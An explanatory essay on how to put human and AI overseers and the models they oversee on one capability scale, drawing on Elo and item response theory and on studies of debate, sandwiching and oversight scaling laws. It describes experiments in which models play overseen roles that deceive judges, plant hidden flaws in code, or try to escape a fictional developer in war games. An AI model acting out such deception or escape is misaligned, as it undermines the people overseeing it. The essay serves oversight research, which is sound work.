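# Placing human overseers and AI models on a common capability scale

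## What does it take to put a judge and a model on one scale?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Companies steer language models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This method depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) want supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model has knowledge its supervisors lack or tries to mislead them.

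Experiments on the problem pair an overseen model, which produces an answer, argument or action, with a judge, a person or weaker AI model that decides whether it is right. In the best-known arrangement, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If so, a judge who could not have found the answer alone may still recognise it after two able opponents have attacked each other's case.

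The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, according to the summary of experiments in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) doesn't require the consultant to defend wrong answers, which makes consultancy a stronger baseline.

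### Sandwiching, and the five-minute judge

Checking whether a judge decided correctly requires someone who knows the right answer, and nobody does when a model is more capable than every person. Sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using tasks where the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result.

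Bowman and colleagues ran a relaxed version in which participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The model was a 2022 dialogue assistant with 52 billion parameters. They used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU's questions come mostly from practice exams for school, university and professional students, while QuALITY's are about short stories of roughly 5,000 words.

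| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit on QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the model alone or people working without it. Each test had four participants and each condition had 100 questions, so the scores should not be read as precise to the decimal.

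MMLU has a built-in gap between judge and model because most people have never studied most of its subjects. QuALITY has no such gap, since any college-educated adult with fluent English can answer the questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes, so their judges missed most of the text while the model had all of it. Experimenters like time limits because they imitate a much wider gap without a harder test or less able people. The answer key also stays trustworthy, since unhurried readers get nearly everything right. A shorter limit can widen the gap further. The QuALITY paper found, for example, that even well-motivated readers could not answer reliably with 45 seconds of access to the passage.

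Two participants, one on each test, were too good for the sandwiching design, which needs the model to be more capable than the unaided person. One scored 84% on MMLU without help, while the other four averaged 57%. The other scored 89% on timed QuALITY, while the rest averaged 49%. Both beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues excluded them, and admit that doing so makes it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless. To make that decision, they had to place a person and a model on the same scale, and they used the most readily available one, percentage correct on the task.

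Other experimenters have created the gap by hiding information from the judge. In early debate studies on QuALITY, the judge saw the story briefly, and debate brought no significant improvement. Debate did help when Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge entirely. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that they attributed the difference partly to the larger gap and partly to longer debates and judges who could ask questions. A judge with no text is surely further below the debaters than a judge who has a few minutes with it, but without a unit for the gap, it is impossible to say how much further, or whether that is enough to explain the change in result.

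### The oversight curve

An oversight curve plots a judge's success rate against the capability gap between the judge and the model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models the chance of successful oversight as a function of the overseer's ability and the overseen system's ability. For a gap of 400 points of general rating, the paper calculates that the best chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger system, succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 9.4% of the time in a war game about an AI escaping its developer. These percentages are informative only if a 400-point gap has a clear meaning.

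The gap between a judge and a model is the difference between their scores, so both scores must be in the same unit. If the unit is percentage correct, the model leads the unaided people by 8.4 points on MMLU and by 18.3 on timed QuALITY. With the published estimate for QuALITY readers who have no time limit, the people lead by 26.6 points, even though the model is the same. All these figures are correct, but each applies only to one test under one set of rules. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of benchmark averages. A model's 79.8% on a mathematics competition can't be used to estimate its chance of solving a particular problem, even if that problem is plainly easy or plainly hard.

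Many oversight studies only rank judges and models by capability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue before human non-experts and a range of other models. They used leaderboards to establish that the debater outranked the model judges. For the human judges, they relied on lack of expertise, which they checked with a test before the debate. The humans answered 48.5% of two-choice questions correctly, which is about chance. The researchers conclude that the capability gap is largest for humans and open-source models and smallest for proprietary models, though they call the measure imperfect. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups judges into "tiers". Its protocol, in which two consultants work through their disagreement together, beats debate by 6.3%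 with the weakest judge but loses to it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. These results are useful, but the tiers don't measure how far apart the judges are, so the spacing between them on a chart is arbitrary.

Three units are serious candidates for the scale. A task rating is based on wins and losses at the oversight task itself, such as judging debates. A general rating comes from a leaderboard or a set of benchmarks and summarizes ability across many tasks in one number. Human time expresses ability as how long a person would have to work to perform equally well.

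### From chess points to exam questions

Both kinds of rating usually rest on a formula from chess. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised it to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R_{\text{self}})/400}}$$

Here $P$ is the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. For a player 200 points ahead, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is 0.316, and $P$ is 1/1.316, or 0.76.

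| Rating lead | Odds for the stronger side | Stronger side's expected score | Weaker side's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 24% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 9% |

The number 400 is a convention inherited from chess. The US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of a "class" of players, and University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) shows how dividing the rating difference by 400 gives a player who is one class ahead an expected score of very nearly 75%.

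Underneath lies an older statistical model. Ernst Zermelo described it in 1928, and Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952, gave it their names. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect the arguments for it. Each competitor $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is $i$'s share of the total:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

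Setting $\pi = 10^{R/400}$ and dividing the numerator and denominator by $\pi_i$ gives the Elo formula. With natural logarithms, $\lambda = \ln \pi$, the log-odds of a win are $\lambda_i - \lambda_j$, and one unit of $\lambda$ is about 174 Elo points.

The rating model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. In Elo points, these are leads of 191 and 120, which add up to 311. This makes ratings attractive for oversight, because the formula can predict how the weakest judge would do against the strongest model without testing them against each other. But the assumption can fail. If a judge catches every arithmetic error but falls for every appeal to authority, no single rating will fit its results against all opponents.

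The link function, the curve that converts a rating difference into a probability, is another assumption. Hamilton and colleagues note that replacing Elo's logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution usually changes little, but real results can depart from both curves. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) recounts that the international chess federation found that game results did not follow the probabilities in its own handbook, and compressed its rating system in March 2024 to bring the two back into line. Chess ratings needed this correction even after decades of recorded games, so ratings fitted to a few hundred AI debates deserve some suspicion.

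People and models seldom play each other at anything, but they can sit the same exam. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that psychologists use to analyse tests, estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions on one scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives a person of ability $\lambda$ facing a question of difficulty $\delta$ this chance of success:

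$$P = \frac{e^{\lambda - \delta}}{1 + e^{\lambda - \delta}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of the opponent. Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and someone one unit above it succeeds 73% of the time.

Hamilton and colleagues give a second route between the two, which Andrich worked out in 1978. If a person and a model answer the same question and exactly one gets it right, the odds that it was the person are $e^{\lambda_{\text{person}} - \delta}$ to $e^{\lambda_{\text{model}} - \delta}$. The question's difficulty, $\delta$, cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry odds for a match between them. Each question that only one of them gets right can therefore be treated as a game they played, so a shared exam can be used in place of a tournament.

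The cancellation is less exact in practice than in the algebra. Zhou and colleagues object that the values item response theory yields for AI systems depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks the analysis includes. An item's difficulty, when estimated from people, may not hold for models, which fail at some tasks that people find trivial.

### What each kind of scale lets one say

Suppose a judge is rated 1,000 and the model it oversees 1,400. Whether the model is "40% more able" depends on what kind of scale the ratings form. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard classification, which sorts scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing information.

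On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1, the softest, to 10, the hardest, but any other rising set of numbers would work as well. An ordinal scale of ability can show that a judge is weaker than a model. If judge A ranks below judge B, and both rank below the model, it can also show that the gap between A and the model is wider than the gap between B and the model. It can't show whether the step from the first tier to the second is the same size as the step from the second to the third.

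An interval scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of Celsius, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Subtracting one score from another cancels the arbitrary zero, so we can say that two gaps are equal or that one is double the other, but not that the model is twice as able as its judge.

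Ratio scales, such as length and duration, also have a true zero. Ten minutes is twice as long as five minutes in any unit, so it is meaningful to say that one judge had half as much time as another.

Elo ratings behave like an interval scale if the model behind them fits. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) states that only differences between ratings are meaningful, and anchors its own scale at 1500. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates AI models by what they build, sets its average at 1000, so a rating of 1,200 on one scale can't be compared with 1,200 on the other. The 40% in the example therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. The 400-point gap corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, but only in the kind of contest that produced the ratings.

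Human time poses a different problem. Minutes form a ratio scale, but a judge's skill may not rise in proportion to them. If a story takes twenty minutes to read, going from five minutes to ten probably helps a reader far more than going from sixty to sixty-five.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's scheme to choose statistical methods, and Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal numbers often leads to fruitful results. But the distinction between ordinal and interval scales still matters for an oversight curve. Saying that success falls by a given amount for every 100 points of gap requires equal intervals, and so does extending the curve to untested gaps. On an ordinal axis, anyone can turn a steadily falling curve into a straight line by moving the tick marks.

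## Can an overseer be rated by wins and losses on the oversight task?

The most literal way to rate a judge is to have it oversee models and count how often it succeeds. Each attempt is a game. The judge wins if it reaches the right verdict or stops the overseen model, and otherwise the model wins. Engels and colleagues rated AI models this way, both as judges and as overseen models, and the same arithmetic could be applied to a human judge.

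### One matrix, two ratings per model

Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and the overseen model the Houdini. Every Guard plays every Houdini many times, and the share of games the Guard wins goes into a table with a row for each Guard and a column for each Houdini. A computer then searches for the ratings that best reproduce this win matrix. If $\hat{p}_{GH}$ is the observed share for Guard $G$ against Houdini $H$, and $p_{GH}$ is the share the Elo formula predicts from their ratings, the best ratings maximise

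$$\sum_{G,H} \hat{p}_{GH} \log p_{GH} + (1-\hat{p}_{GH}) \log (1-p_{GH})$$

Each cell adds the most to the fit's score when prediction and observation agree, and confident predictions that turn out wrong lower the score the most. The confidence intervals come from repeating the fit on 200 resampled versions of the data.

Each model plays both roles, so it gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Separate ratings make it possible to check whether models that get better at catching deception also get better at practising it. Both ratings are on the same scale, so the difference between them predicts how often a model playing Guard would beat a copy of itself playing Houdini. Guards never play each other, so two Guards can be compared only because they faced the same Houdinis.

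### How the ratings changed with model strength

The researchers had 14 models play four games. The models were available in early 2025 and ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o. The researchers measured each model's general strength by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. These ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377.

| Game | The Guard's job | Guard rating in stronger models | Houdini rating in stronger models |
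|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one hidden Mafia player through discussion and votes | Rises, more steeply than the Houdini's | Rises |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds, without seeing the source text | Rises | Nearly flat |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in an edited program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply from a lower level |
| Wargames | Contain an AI that tries to escape a fictional company over five simulated months | Rises | Mostly flat |

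The flat Houdini line in Debate is the most encouraging result for oversight. It comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and, with more noise, on PrOntoQA's logic puzzles. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, neither side's rating changed much. Engels and colleagues conclude that a correct verdict depends mainly on the judge and hardly on the debaters, so a good judge might still reach correct verdicts when the models are very persuasive.

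That reading may be too hopeful. Each cell of the matrix pairs one judge with one debater model, which presumably argues both sides. A stronger model would then argue better for both the true and the false answer, and the two improvements may cancel out. If so, we could learn little from the flat line about whether a strong model can deceive a judge when no equally strong opponent contradicts it. The test also used only 20 questions from each dataset.

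Wargames has a different weakness, because its ratings depend partly on what the narrator judges plausible. Nobody can check whether an imaginary AI would really have escaped, so a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the story and declares the winner. The slope of the Houdini line is also not entirely clear. The paper describes it as mostly constant, but Engels and colleagues write in a plain-language summary that it rises, only more slowly and less cleanly than the Guard line.

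In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis barely got past 50% against the weakest Guards. Stronger models won more often because they more often produced a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models. The rising Houdini line therefore reflects better programming rather than greater deceptiveness. A task rating can't distinguish the two because it records only who won each game.

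### Adding a person

Each person is added to the matrix as a new row. Someone who is tested with five minutes per judgment and again with an hour needs two rows, because the rating describes a person working within a given time limit. Pooling several people into one row is easier, but it would hide differences like those between most of Bowman and colleagues' participants and the two they excluded for being too good.

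A person's results share a scale with the models' results only if the person faces some of the same Houdinis under the same rules. This is fairly easy in Debate because the judge reads a finished transcript, which experimenters can store and show to people months later. In Wargames, the Guard makes new plans every simulated month, so a person would have to play live against models that their makers may since have altered or withdrawn. Engels and colleagues ran into this problem when the service they used to access Gemini Pro stopped offering it, so they left the model out of Debate.

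People also remember questions they have seen, whereas a model can judge the same debate twice from a clean start. Someone who has spent five minutes on a question can't then be tested on it afresh with a one-hour limit, so each time limit needs its own questions, assigned at random so that none gets the easy ones.

Suppose a person with five minutes per debate judges 100 debates by a model with a rating of 1000, and gets 64 right. Turning the Elo formula round gives the person's lead:

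$$400 \log_{10} \frac{0.64}{0.36} \approx 100$$

The person's rating is therefore 1100. How firm that number is depends on the number of judgments $n$ and the success rate $p$. The usual 95% margin of error, in Elo points, is

$$1.96 \times \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}} = \frac{340.5}{\sqrt{100 \times 0.64 \times 0.36}} \approx 71$$

So the rating is 1100, give or take 71. At the bottom of that range, the person would beat this model 54% of the time, and at the top, 73%. The 100 judgments took more than eight hours. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of judgments, reducing it to 20 points would take about 1,260 judgments, or 105 hours of one person's reading. Models are far easier to rate. Engels and colleagues ran 50 Wargames for every pairing of 13 models, which gives each Guard 650 games and a margin of about 27 points if the results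 are near even.

Even the 71 points are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the model's rating of 1000 is exact, that the 100 verdicts are independent, and that the person doesn't improve with practice.

A close match yields the most information per game, because the product $p(1-p)$ in the formula is largest at even odds. If the person had been right 90% of the time, the same 100 judgments would have left a margin of error of 113 points. Large capability gaps are therefore harder to measure directly, since the matches are lopsided. Experimenters can instead measure a chain of closer matches and add up the differences, provided they accept the assumption that odds multiply.

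### What guessing does to the rating

A debate judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The 64% in the example therefore includes some luck, and the standard correction tries to remove it. If $g$ is the chance level, the corrected rate is

$$p' = \frac{p-g}{1-g} = \frac{0.64-0.50}{0.50} = 0.28$$

This assumes that the judge knows the answer 28% of the time and otherwise guesses blindly, getting half of those guesses right. A rate of 28% corresponds to a rating difference of $400 \log_{10}(0.28/0.72)$, or −164 points. The judge's rating is now 836, which is 164 points below the model's rather than 100 points above it.

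| Judge is right | Lead over the model, uncorrected | Lead over the model, corrected for 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No finite value |
| 55% | +35 | −382 |
| 64% | +100 | −164 |
| 75% | +191 | 0 |
| 90% | +382 | +241 |
| 99% | +798 | +676 |

Both ratings are defensible because they measure different things. The uncorrected rating describes the contest as people and models play it. A company that relies on a verdict benefits as much from a lucky right answer as from an informed one. The uncorrected scale can also represent a judge who does worse than chance because a skilful debater misleads them.

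The corrected rating estimates how often the judge could tell which answer was right, so it is the more sensible choice for comparing a two-answer debate with a task where guesses rarely succeed. But it assumes that a judge who can't tell picks at random, which is a poor description of someone who has just heard an eloquent argument for the wrong side. It is also undefined for judges who score at or below chance, so the human non-experts in Carro and colleagues' study, who scored slightly below chance before any debate, would have no corrected rating.

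No one can defend mixing corrected and uncorrected results. A study that corrected its human judges' results but not its models' would report a 264-point gap between identical records. The two scales also give different predictions. Against an opponent 200 points stronger than the first, the judge would succeed 36% of the time on the uncorrected scale and 55% on the corrected one. The correction also makes the estimate less certain, because it stretches differences near the chance level. The 100 judgments are consistent with a success rate of 55% to 73%, which after correction places the judge anywhere from about 400 to about 20 points below the model.

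Engels and colleagues fit the Elo formula directly to win rates without correcting for chance, so in Debate a judge who guesses would be rated equal to every debater. The chance level differs between games. In their version of Mafia, villagers who voted at random would still eliminate the Mafia player in 37.5% of games if the first vote came before the first killing, and in 46.7% if it came after. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran language models through 22 social games. To account for chance in the games with hidden roles, they also calculated the difference between the two sides' ratings when every player moves at random. That difference comes from the game's rules, so only what exceeds it can reflect the players' skill.

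### CodeElo: models among human competitors

Researchers have already placed people and models on one task scale in competitive programming. Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests and gives every contestant a rating. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, took 54 of its contests from May to November 2024 and submitted solutions by 33 models to the site for grading, with up to eight attempts per problem. They then worked out where each model would have finished among the human contestants. The model's rating for a contest is the value of $r$ that solves

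$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+10^{(r-r_i)/400}}$$

where $m$ is the model's place and $r_i$ the rating of contestant $i$. Each term is the chance that contestant $i$ beats a player rated $r$, so the sum is the number of people who should finish ahead of such a player. The equation picks the rating at which that number matches the result.

The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, was rated 1578, above 89% of the site's users. Most of the others ranked in the bottom quarter. Those scores are now out of date, but the variation behind them is still instructive. o1-mini performed like a player rated 1197 (about the 58th percentile of human ratings on the site) in the contests that included the hardest division, and like one rated 1906 (nearly the 97th) in the second-easiest division. For most models, ratings from single contests had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, and averaging over all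 54 contests reduced this to about 50. If an oversight experiment used only one set of debate topics, its ratings might be just as unstable without anyone noticing.

The method's treatment of time is a limitation for anyone copying it. Quan and colleagues assumed that models answer within the first minute and gave them no time penalty, while human contestants work under time pressure. The human ratings describe people's performance under contest conditions, and the scale doesn't cover how the same people would perform with a week to think.

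CodeElo could also draw on a large population of people who already had ratings, which no oversight study has. Oversight researchers would have to produce these ratings themselves, and the results would depend on the method they chose. Many game sites update ratings after every game by a constant $K$ times the difference between the actual and the expected result. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on an agent that won 946 of 1,147 ranked games of an online strategy game. Whether it was the top-rated player depends heavily on $K$, since the chance that someone else had at least as high a rating was 0.3% with $K$ at 10 and 25% with $K$ at 40. Fitting ratings to all games at once, as Engels and colleagues did, needs no such constant.

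### RankJudge: judges against test items

CodeElo includes people on its scale but rates them on writing programs. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates judges on how well they judge, but all 21 of its judges are models. Each judge reads two conversations between a user and an assistant about the same source material, one of which contains a planted flaw. The judge is scored as if playing against the pair of conversations. Each failure by the judge counts as a win for the pair, so the pair also gets a difficulty rating, much as an exam question does in the Rasch model. On 652 pairs, the judges' ratings ranged from 762 for the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

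Tang and colleagues use a scoring rule that makes guesses unlikely to earn credit. A judge must correctly name the better conversation, the turn that contains the flaw, and which of seven types the flaw is. A random guess gets the conversation right half the time, but the conversation and the type together only once in 14 tries, and having to name the turn lowers the odds further. When the researchers dropped the flaw type, the order of the judges hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 means an identical order), but the gaps between them narrowed. The scoring rule therefore matters little for finding the best judge, but it matters a great deal for an oversight curve, which is drawn from those gaps.

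Many judges can misjudge the same ambiguous pair, so Tang and colleagues treat all the verdicts on a pair as a cluster when they calculate margins of error. Their margins are about 40 points in the middle of the table and 80 for the top judge, which won most of its games so easily that the results give little information about how far ahead it is. A debate experiment that shows every judge the same 20 questions needs to cluster its verdicts by question in the same way.

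Two models ranked higher as judges when they had written the test conversations themselves. GPT-5.5 came second on its own conversations but seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept nearly the same order. A human judge has no such connection to the test material, so a comparison of people with models should exclude as a judge any model that helped write the conversations.

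Adding people to this design would take relatively little work, since the pairs are fixed and new judges can be given the same ones. A random tenth of the verdicts reproduced the order of the judges with a rank correlation above 0.95. But because the conversations are fixed, a good rating in RankJudge shows that a judge finds flaws, not whether the judge withstands a debater who argues back and has a reason to hide them.

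### Cyclic results and perfect records

Both precedents, like the win matrix, reduce each player to one number, which can fail even when every game is fair. Suppose judge A is right 70% of the time against model X and 50% against model Y, while judge B is right 50% of the time against X and 70% against Y. The best-fitting ratings make the two judges equal and the two models equal, so they predict 60% for all four pairings. Each prediction is off by ten percentage points, and the ratings omit the useful fact that A should oversee X and B should oversee Y. Such mismatches seem likely when people and models are in the same matrix, because a person short of time and a weak model probably fail on different debates.

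Direct contests can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* points out that a ranking based on one fixed opponent can then change when that opponent is replaced. Using several opponents helps to expose the problem, because experimenters can compare the observed share of wins in each pairing with the predicted share. Even in chess, some researchers don't trust the assumption that only the difference between two players' ratings matters. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) instead estimates the chances of each result from both ratings separately.

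Ratings can also rank models well but get the distances between them wrong. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* had eight AI judges choose between answers from 55 models and compared the resulting ratings with those from human votes. The rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, but the ratings were off by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average. The AI judges tended to rate strong models too high and weak ones too low.

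Perfect records cause a simpler problem, because the Elo formula turns a 100% success rate into an infinite lead. The Generals.io agent won all 13 of its rated games against an earlier bot, but we can only conclude that its lead is probably more than about 235 points. With a smaller lead, it would win all 13 less than once in 20 tries. Nearly perfect records are also a problem, because a single verdict can change the rating a lot. A judge with 98 correct verdicts out of 100 is 676 points ahead of the model, and one with 99 is 798 points ahead. That one verdict adds 122 points, while going from 64 to 65 adds only about 8.

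One way to keep such ratings finite is to add a pull towards the average to the Bradley-Terry model, as He et al. do, but the ratings then depend partly on how strong the pull is. Tang et al. drop any pair on which all judges succeed or all fail, because it can't separate one judge from another. Using opponents closer in ability is the better remedy where they exist.

### Why a rating does not carry over to another task

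SocialGym illustrates how little a rating on one task may reveal about performance on another. Its ten models played every game under a common tournament scheme, and none was best at all of them. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, finished last overall but first in three games, including one about bluffing past an inspector.

Switching sides within a game could matter as much as switching games. In Resistance, a team must keep hidden spies off its missions. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of all on the team's side, 1296, but was middling as a spy, at 1076. Qwen2.5-3B did better as a spy, at 1050, than on the team's side, where its 603 was the lowest rating of all. This supports Engels and colleagues' decision to give every model two ratings. It also suggests that a person's skill at deceiving others in Mafia would be a poor guide to how well they catch a deceiver.

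Changing only the answer format can change how judges rank. Tang and colleagues had their 21 models score conversations one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10, and derived the winner of each pair from the scores. On the same 100 pairs, the rank correlation with the judges' direct comparisons was 0.81.

Each task's rating scale also has its own arbitrary zero, so an experimenter who wanted to use a person's debate rating in Mafia would need new games, with enough players rated in both to show whether the two skills are correlated.

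## Can one general rating cover both models and people?

A task rating applies to only one task, so a chart that covers several tasks needs another measure of ability on its horizontal axis. Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings. A person can be plotted on such a chart only if they also have a general rating.

### Chatbot Arena and its voters

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings for the models. People only vote and don't submit answers of their own, so no person has an Arena rating.

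Researchers could change that by showing voters a person's answer next to a model's without saying which is which. But the rating would then measure how well someone writes answers that strangers like, and a careful judge who writes dull prose might do badly. A more basic problem is that voters can favour the correct answer only if they recognise it. When a question is beyond them, they can judge by little except length, tone and confidence. Arena ratings therefore depend on the same unaided human judgment that scalable oversight is meant to improve on.

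*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised the leaderboard's procedures and found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the published score. If 27 versions were equally good, and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top one would look about 20 points better than it was. Engels and colleagues list margins of error of at most 8 points for their 14 models, but these reflect only the randomness of the votes. Engels and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and still consider the ratings a reasonably reliable stand-in for general intelligence.

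### From a general rating to a task rating

Engels and colleagues assume that a model's general rating $g$ determines its task rating $E$ in three stages. Below some level $g_1$, the model is too weak to play the game properly, and its task rating stays at a floor, $E_1$. Above that level, the task rating rises in a straight line. From $g_2$ onwards, the model plays as well as the game allows, and its rating stays at a ceiling, $E_2$:

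$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } \alpha = \frac{E_2 - E_1}{g_2 - g_1}$$

The slope $\alpha$ is the number of task points gained per general point. Suppose a Houdini is evenly matched with a Guard and then gains 100 general points. With a slope of 0.5, it gains 50 task points and wins 57% of its games. With a slope of 2, it gains 200 task points and wins 76%.

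The researchers first tried the relation on a toy game, Counting-to-21. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. As expected, the ratings were flat among the weakest models, then rose, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Some models were off the fitted line, particularly those with low Arena ratings. Engels and colleagues suggest that Arena ratings may partly reflect how well a model suits people's preferences rather than how intelligent it is.

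Counting-to-21 is a favourable test for this theory because a solved game must have a ceiling, whereas nobody knows whether catching a deceptive model has one. The researchers also admit that the straight middle section is a simplification. For the four oversight games, they chose between a plain line and versions with a floor, a ceiling or both, using a criterion that rewards fit to the data and penalises each extra parameter.

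The success rates they calculate for a gap of 400 general points are extrapolations. The 14 models span only 274 points, so the calculation has to extend the fitted lines past the tested models, and it assumes that the lines don't reach a ceiling on the way.

Experimenters could use the relation to give a person a general rating indirectly, by measuring the person's task rating as a Guard and finding the general rating at which the Guard line has the same height. But a shallow line magnifies errors. The person in the earlier example, who judged 100 debates, had a task rating with a margin of 71 points either way. With a slope of 0.5, this becomes 142 general points either way, an interval wider than the range of models in the study. On a nearly flat line, such as the Guards' in Backdoor Code, almost any general rating would fit the person's task rating. Someone who is good at Mafia and bad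 at reading code would also get a different "general" rating from each game.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, bases its general rating on benchmark scores instead of votes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It combines about 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, comes from item response theory:

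$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which measures how fast scores change around the point where capability equals difficulty. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

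| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models needn't have taken the same benchmarks, as long as their benchmarks overlap enough to connect them. Only differences affect the predictions, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

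The effect of that 20-point lead on success depends on the benchmark. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 5 on WeirdML ($e^{0.08 \times 20}$) and by about 67 on ARC-AGI ($e^{0.21 \times 20}$). An oversight study that used ECI would therefore have to estimate how a lead in points changes the odds of success on each task, as it would with Arena ratings.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the equal steps come from the assumed link function, and that benchmark designers tend to build tests that separate the models available at the time.

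People have no ECI under the current method because it is fitted only to models' scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and most groups of people have too few published results to meet that requirement. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Many human experts would have the same problem.

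### Entering people as if they were models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to put models and people on one general scale anyway. Its *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* collects human scores from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, sorts them into groups such as "Average Human" and "Domain Expert", and enters each group into the fit as though it were another model.

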